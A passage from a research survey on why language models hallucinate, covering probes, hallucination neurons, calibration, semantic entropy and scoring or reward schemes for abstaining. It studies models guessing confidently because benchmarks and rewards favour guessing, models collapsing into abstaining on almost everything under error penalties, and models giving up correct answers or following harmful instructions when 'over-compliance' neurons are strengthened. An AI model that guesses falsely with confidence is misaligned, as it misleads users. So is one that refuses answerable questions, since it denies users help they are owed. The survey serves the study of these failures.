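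Probes do much worse on new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than measures based on the model's output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, suggest a geometric reason. They averaged the difference between activations for correct and wrong answers over 50 examples to get a direction for scoring new answers. In two of the three models compared, the directions for school science, high-school biology and common misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another, so an answer's score along one direction gives almost no information about its score along another.

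As a detector of single wrong answers, Armstrong and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of only 0.69, against 0.58 for the probability of the answer. (The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more cautious conclusion.)

### Hallucination neurons

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and a large model has hundreds of thousands or more. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few neurons could predict false answers. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining. They then trained a probe to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible. In all six models, the probe needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

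The table shows how often these probes classified an answer correctly when half of the answers were false. The "Invented" column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | Trivia | Web questions | Biomedical | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 86.6% |
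| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 67.2% | 74.3% | 96.7% |

Probes using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached between 56% and 68% accuracy on trivia, so the selected neurons do carry extra information. The probes trained on trivia lost some accuracy on the other real questions. On the invented questions, all of them did very well except the one for Llama-3.1-8B, which did worse than chance. For Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 81% on the invented questions, only 10 points below the 91% for the selected neurons.

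Gao and colleagues then strengthened and weakened the neurons. Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers therefore associate the neurons with "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the result is untrue. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training had changed them very little. This supports the view that the tendency begins in pretraining, although "compliance" doesn't fit a base model well, because a base model only continues text.

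A replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors, but gave less support to the idea that those neurons are special. A probe using nine of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B got an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.87 on biomedical questions. But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons the method selected were strongly correlated with others it had not selected. The method also often picked different neurons when the researchers resampled the training data, so many different small sets probably carry the same signal.

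Switching off the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Accuracy might be expected to rise if the nine neurons produced false answers, but Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have scored lower because it abstained more often.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports a more negative result with five other models and six subjects. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.56 on the others. Some probes did much worse than guessing on a new subject. Switching off the neurons changed the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

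The test covered very different tasks, including judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgments and spotting vulnerable code, and it counted any wrong label as a hallucination. When a task has only a few possible labels, a probe may also learn which label the model tends to give wrongly, which would be useless or misleading on other tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi's result is good evidence against a universal error detector. It is weaker evidence about whether a probe trained on one set of factual questions will work on another, as it did for Cavus and colleagues.

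### False answers about familiar people

The mistake about Karpathy suggests that probes might miss errors about familiar names. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this by having LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. The model got 8,787 of them wrong. To sort these errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the answer. They called an error associated if this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated otherwise.

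Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be an associated error. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in text. Saying that Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no information, was born in Portland would be an unassociated error. For unassociated errors, the model spread its probability over many possible answers, somewhat like the flat distribution over birthdays. It concentrated its probability on a few answers when it was correct or made an associated error.

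About 84% of the errors were unassociated. Associated errors made up 1% of all answers about the most obscure names and 14% of all answers about the most popular ones. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
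|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well but associated ones poorly. The probability of the answer was no better than guessing at detecting associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the name rather than whether the answer is true.

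Training LLaMA to decline gave a similar result. Once trained to decline questions that led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined 28% of questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish between these two groups. Training it directly on associated errors raised its refusals on them only to 33%.

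The researchers defined associated errors as those in which the model uses the name much as it does in correct answers, which could help explain why attention to the name is such a poor signal for detecting them. The activations at the last token do little better. The definition makes that result less predictable, so it is stronger evidence that these errors and correct answers come from a similar process.

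### Probes and the memory proofs

Guo and Li proved that a model with limited memory does best to give some false claims the same score as facts. Yet probes separate many false answers from correct ones. Both findings can be true because such a model can still reject most false claims. If a share q of false claims have the same score as facts and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 1 − q/2, since a tie counts as half a success. With 2 bits of memory per fact, q is at least 25%, so the AUROC is at most 0.875. Even with an AUROC of 0.93, 14% of false claims could have the same score as facts.

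That calculation covers all possible false claims, but most of these researchers tested their probes on answers that models had actually given. If a model gave only answers with the top score, every false answer would look like a fact, and the AUROC would be 0.5. But models also give answers they could have rejected. A model with 10 bits per fact could reject all 365 dates for about seven in ten people whose birthdays it has never seen. If it gives a date anyway, a probe could in principle flag the date.

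Recognizing a name is also much easier than checking a fact. A list of familiar names needs only one entry per person, however many facts there are about each. Such a list is enough to flag any answer about Michael Batkin, whether it concerns his sport or his birthday. But it doesn't help decide whether Karpathy wrote a particular paper, which is the kind of claim the proof concerns.

The limit on memory also applies to probes. A probe reads activations that the model computes from its stored parameters, and the examples used to train the probe contain little information about other facts. If the model has not kept the information that would distinguish a true date from a false one, a better probe won't recover it. A probe can outperform the model's output only where the model has the information but doesn't use it in its output. Results from Orgad and colleagues, and from Calderon and colleagues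 on facts that models have stored but can't recall, suggest that this happens.

We don't yet know how many errors about familiar names would escape every possible probe. The low scores for associated errors would make sense if many were undetectable, but they don't test Guo and Li's proof. The false claims in the proof pass by chance, among facts that follow no pattern, whereas Chicago is a plausible wrong answer because Obama has a real connection with the city. The scores of 0.58 to 0.69 are also somewhat above guessing, which may be because the models use their memory less efficiently than the theory allows, or because the probes have learned that some types of question produce more errors than others.

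A direct test would be to train networks on random facts, as Guo and Li did, and then probe their false answers at several known levels of memory. Most probing experiments so far have used real facts, in models whose memory for those facts nobody had measured.

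## Tests of how well models judge their own answers

Most people who use a language model can't see its activations, but they can still test its uncertainty. They can ask the same question many times and compare the replies, or ask the model how sure it is. Some services also report token probabilities, which can be used to check the probability of an answer. If models make up answers because they must pick one of many open possibilities, their false answers should usually show signs of uncertainty in these tests.

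### How researchers measure calibration

To test calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0 points |

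To calculate the expected calibration error, answers are grouped by the model's confidence. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For groups of 40, 30 and 30 answers with gaps of 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, it is (40 × 20 + 30 × 10 + 30 × 0) ÷ 100, or 11 points.

Perfect calibration would not make this model's confidence much more informative. If the model lowered its confidence levels to 75%, 60% and 40%, its calibration error would be zero, but a quarter of its most confident answers would still be wrong. The AUROC would stay at 0.66, because the answers would still rank in the same order of confidence.

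### Token probabilities before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) defines two measures that later researchers adopted. Researchers measure P(True) by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading off the probability of the token "True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", predicts whether the model can answer a question. It usually comes from a small classifier added to the model. If three out of ten sampled answers to a question are right, the ideal P(IK) is 0.3.

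OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. The researchers tested this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A to D with how often those options were right.

The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers could indicate how likely they were to be right. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

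*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six open models. It also tested whether the worse calibration comes from post-training itself or from the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
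|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error, so most of the increase came from the training. The increase varied greatly between models, which suggests it depends on the training recipe. Later fine-tuning can undo some of the overconfidence, according to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

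### What models say when asked how sure they are

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for both, separately for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. Since only one option in four is right, a model that answered "100%" every time would have a calibration error of 75 percentage points.

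Some models came close to that. When they gave percentages in the chat format, the post-trained models had calibration errors of 41 to 71 points, with Gemma 3 4B having the largest. The base models' percentages were better, with errors of 17 to 52 points, but still far worse calibrated than their token probabilities. One likely reason is that the token probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't all be high, whereas a model that judges four incompatible answers separately can call each one "90% likely".

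The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

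The question, the answer and what the model had stored about them were the same in both cases, so the model's stated confidence depends partly on the form of the conversation. Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced the calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure, so users can get somewhat better confidence estimates without retraining the model.

### Calibration over meanings

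Open-ended questions, such as one about a person's birthday, do not give the model a short list of answers as multiple-choice tests do. The model can also word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in that answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the questions where the largest group contains 70% of the replies, that group should be right on 70%.

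Researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, other hard factual questions and two sets of math problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, although they got many more answers wrong.

Pretraining doesn't directly penalize miscalibration over meanings, but it can still reduce it. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could lower its average training penalty by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer on all such questions, however the answer is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining finds improvements of this kind if they are easy to learn. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument to show why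 miscalibration should be small after pretraining.

The shift is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

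This theory doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective, and many post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, was much less well calibrated. Both kinds of training are part of post-training, but only fine-tuning on example responses uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining.

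Writing out the reasoning first also worsened calibration on math problems, because a model can't predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of their replies gave it.

These results support the view that a base model spreads its probability when it lacks a fact. They also make it less likely that web-trained models behave like the small model of Zucchet and colleagues, which made confident errors about people it had never seen. But calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model could look well calibrated while being overconfident about unfamiliar people and underconfident about familiar ones. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to be calibrated on questions about common misconceptions, where the training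 text often gives the wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, its answers should change when someone repeats the question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

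To calculate semantic entropy, the researchers first sample several answers to the same question, usually ten. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the researchers calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, a group containing a share p of the answers contributes −p ln p, and the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups.

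Suppose someone asks a model for a person's birthday ten times. Four replies give 15 June in various wordings, three give 3 July, two give 1 January and one gives 30 September. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

Other results would give:

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
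| Groups of four, three, two and one | 1.28 |
| All different | 2.30 |

If a model with a flat distribution over 365 dates were sampled ten times, it would give ten different dates about 88% of the time, and the entropy of its answers would then be at the maximum. A program could then replace the date with "I don't know". The program would not need access to the model's probabilities, but it would have to run the model ten times.

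Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.70 for P(True). They also tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The method picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

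The grouping step in semantic entropy can fail. When a model answered one question with "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the replies agreed. More fundamentally, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give misconceptions learned from the training data as an example.

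### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be self-consistent.

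They then compared how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

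Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected them for having no spread. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative. Token probability was little better than guessing on repeated errors, and P(True) was only moderately better. Probes of the activations did better than either, but also lost accuracy on these errors.

A model can make a self-consistent error even when it is uncertain, and this may explain some of the repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' study. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to one wrong answer and 20% to another, and each is a single token. At a temperature of 1, it would repeat the first answer 15 times in a row about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 94%, and the model would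 repeat it 15 times in a row about 40% of the time.

A different model can often expose such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This low overlap suggests that many of these errors come from how a particular model learned or stored its facts, though the researchers did not test this. If false statements common to all web text were the main cause, the two models should have made the same errors more often.

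### High certainty despite knowing the answer

A model can also give a false answer with high certainty to a question it usually answers correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly when asked directly, then put them into new prompts. One prompt began with a child asking for help with a school project, and another with a story about two students taking a hard test. With the new prompts, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

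The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of these errors counted as certain.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 more ordinary prompts and found that 9% to 43% of errors counted as certain. The share depended heavily on how certainty was measured. For the base version of Mistral-7B, 18% of the errors on trivia counted as certain by first-token probability but only 11% by semantic entropy. On questions that people had typed into Google, the figures were 40% and 20%.

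The word "certain" overstates the models' confidence in some of these errors. In one of the first study's tests, the threshold for Mistral-7B was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded it. For the post-trained version, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

Some questions, however, seem to produce confident errors in a given model even when the prompt changes. When the researchers compared Llama's confident errors on trivia under the two prompts, 27% occurred under both, while random samples of its errors of the same size overlapped by only about 4%.

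These percentages are shares only of errors on questions that the model could reliably answer, because the studies excluded the rest. They would have excluded a question about a birthday missing from the training data, for example. The training data determined the answers to the remaining questions, so forced resolution can't explain these errors. The errors look more like the failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues found, or like a common fact overriding a rarer one.

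### When an early guess shapes the rest of the reply

Longer answers can hide uncertainty in another way. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. It picks "Yes" and adds an explanation of 19 tokens, each with a probability of 98% given the text so far. The average probability per token (the geometric mean) is then 95%, although "Yes" was only slightly more likely than "No". Sampling many replies would reveal the uncertainty, since nearly half of them would begin with "No".

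Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could therefore have rejected most of these false claims, but made them because the claims fitted the answers they had already given.

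*Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024), a review, attributes the effect to post-training examples, which tend to put the answer before the explanation. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) adds that a false statement in the text strengthens the model's associations with further false statements. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured higher confidence when an answer appeared as the model's own, which may be related.

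The 2023 percentages come from old models tested on questions chosen to bring out the problem. Current reasoning models write out their work first, so they don't have to commit to an answer in the first word.

Reasoning before answering can keep a model from committing to an answer too early, but it doesn't ensure that the model recovers from a wrong step. In Nakkiran and colleagues' math tests, many individual replies were wrong even though the most common answer was right. The tests used base models without special training in reasoning, and the mistakes may have come late in the work. Researchers could measure how often current reasoning models recover by inserting a false step into their reasoning and counting how often they correct it.

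### How many false answers come from uncertainty

The share of a model's errors that it makes with high confidence depends on how hard the questions are, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a model has 95% confidence in some of its answers and 30% in the others. On a hard test, it might be confident about 200 of 1,000 answers. It would then give 10 false answers with high confidence and 560 with low confidence, so about 2% of its errors would be confident ones. On an easier test of the same length, it might be confident about 900 answers. It would then give 45 false answers with high confidence and 70 with low confidence, which raises the share to about 39%.

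The measurements fit this pattern. On Cheang and colleagues' test, which was hard for LLaMA-3-8B, the model spread its probability over many answers in about 84% of its errors. The other errors were much more common for popular names. As Farquhar and colleagues argue, the good average performance of semantic entropy also suggests that many errors on ordinary factual questions vary between samples.

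Most false answers about obscure facts seem to be forced choices, in which the model spread its probability over several answers but its reply gave only one. This explanation works less well for familiar subjects, where a model more often concentrates its probability on a wrong answer. Post-training makes the two cases harder to distinguish because it can raise a model's confidence without adding knowledge.

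Nearly all of these figures come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and they may not hold for the strongest current models. If those models follow the trend Tan and colleagues found, they will make fewer errors overall, but asking the same question again will expose a smaller share of those errors.

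## Experiments on scoring and reward

Many false answers come with measurable signs of uncertainty, so developers could train a model to abstain when those signs appear. Released models still often guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to scoring. Most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models.

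### Why a guess never loses

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p points if it answers and zero if it abstains. For an unknown birthday, p is 1/365, which is small but more than zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever a model believes about the right answer, at least one specific answer has some chance of being right. Adding a search engine doesn't change this, because a search can also fail.

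In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one always signals uncertainty properly and the other guesses when unsure. If both are asked for 3,650 unknown birthdays, the guesser will get about ten right and give about 3,640 false dates. A test that counts only correct answers will rank the guesser higher.

To find out how common such tests are, the researchers examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. These included multiple-choice science exams, competition math, software repair and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with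 flaws such as hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score below a made-up answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that metric is a poor substitute for an error penalty. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey covers prominent tests, not a random sample. One of the leaderboards draws on a collection of hundreds of tests. A few of these accept "I don't know" as an answer, but they don't count toward the leaderboard's main ranking.

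### What an error should cost

A penalty for errors can make guessing unprofitable. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The table shows a model's expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

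| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but the correct penalty is 3, as in the version published in *Nature*. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 2/3.

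An examiner can give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. With scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, a scheme that penalizes errors but rewards the same behavior.

### Telling the model the penalty

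If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its guessing to suit it, so it will do badly if it abstains often when errors carry no penalty or guesses often when each error loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state how errors and abstentions will count. A single model could then do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

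They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, the program gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows how this check changed each model's results.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score with L = 1, rubric stated |
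|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, which measures only accuracy, the check appears to make all four models worse. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points, but judging from the published scores, it also cut the share of false answers from about 44% to 14%.

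The penalty accounts for most of the reversal in the verdict. When the researchers left the rubric out of the prompt but still subtracted a point for each error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rubric raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the check, and all the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models abstained far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The prompt had stated the scoring rule, so the models either overestimated their chances of being right or answered even when they estimated that those chances were too low.

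The researchers also repeated OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini. When the prompt specifies no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini guesses too and overtakes o4-mini in accuracy.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rubric | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
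| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini missed few correct answers by abstaining. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. When it could choose which questions to answer, 43% of its answers were right, so its abstentions were far from random.

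### Rewards for correct answers only

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score counts only correct answers, the argument about tests applies directly to training.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, then tested whether the models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. These were either math problems with a key number missing or factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Every model declined less often after training. On one set of math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the refusal rate after training was 2% or less.

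The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the same unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable math problems was 0 to 7 points lower than after ordinary training.

It also declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues interpret this as learning to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but that conclusion is premature because all the answerable test questions were about math. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done just as well. A question about where aliens are also differs from one about a person's birthday, which has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

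### Penalties for errors in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models on ordinary factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the rule with L = 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. On average over four sets of questions, without a search tool, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong after training that treated abstentions as errors. After training that scored abstentions as 0, it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, which is about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

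The downside can be much greater. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on questions people had typed into Google, without supplying any documents.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Error penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

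Right-or-wrong training eliminated abstention, as expected, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers because the model answered correctly much more often. Rewarding guesses can therefore help a model produce facts it had trouble recalling, and a penalty that discourages attempts may reduce this benefit.

KARL is designed to keep the benefit by making the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer. If at least one of the model's sampled answers to a question is right, KARL penalizes an abstention as severely as an error. If none is right, it rewards abstaining. Early in training, some questions also use a plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model gets better at answering before it learns to abstain.

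Which of these models is best depends on how many points are deducted for an error. Per 100 questions, KARL gives 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones than right-or-wrong training, so it scores higher if the deduction is more than about half a point. The model trained with the fixed penalty gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 5.2 fewer wrong ones than KARL, so it scores higher than KARL if the deduction is more than 1.5 points. If the deduction is more than about 3 points, abstaining on every question scores higher than any of the models.

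### Models that stop answering

The fixed penalty harmed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct far more. The model got 23% of the same questions right before training and 37% after right-or-wrong training. With the penalty, it got 11.9% right and abstained on 83%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how training compares a model's answers to the same question. Early on, many groups of sampled replies contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores higher. The model can therefore learn to abstain on nearly everything before it learns which questions it can answer.

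*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a collapse can continue even when training includes a safeguard against it. If a model answers with probability a, the strength of the training signal about whether to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no training signal to start again.

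Developers usually add a penalty that should pull the model back if it moves too far from the original. Che and colleagues show that the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor, so its pull weakens along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero because the model makes fewer errors, so the collapse looks like an improvement on a chart of training progress.

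The proof assumes that answering everything would lose points on average, and that learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easier ones. In a test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering some questions within ten training steps, even though it could still solve them. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, so collapse is not certain.

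### Rewards for accurate confidence

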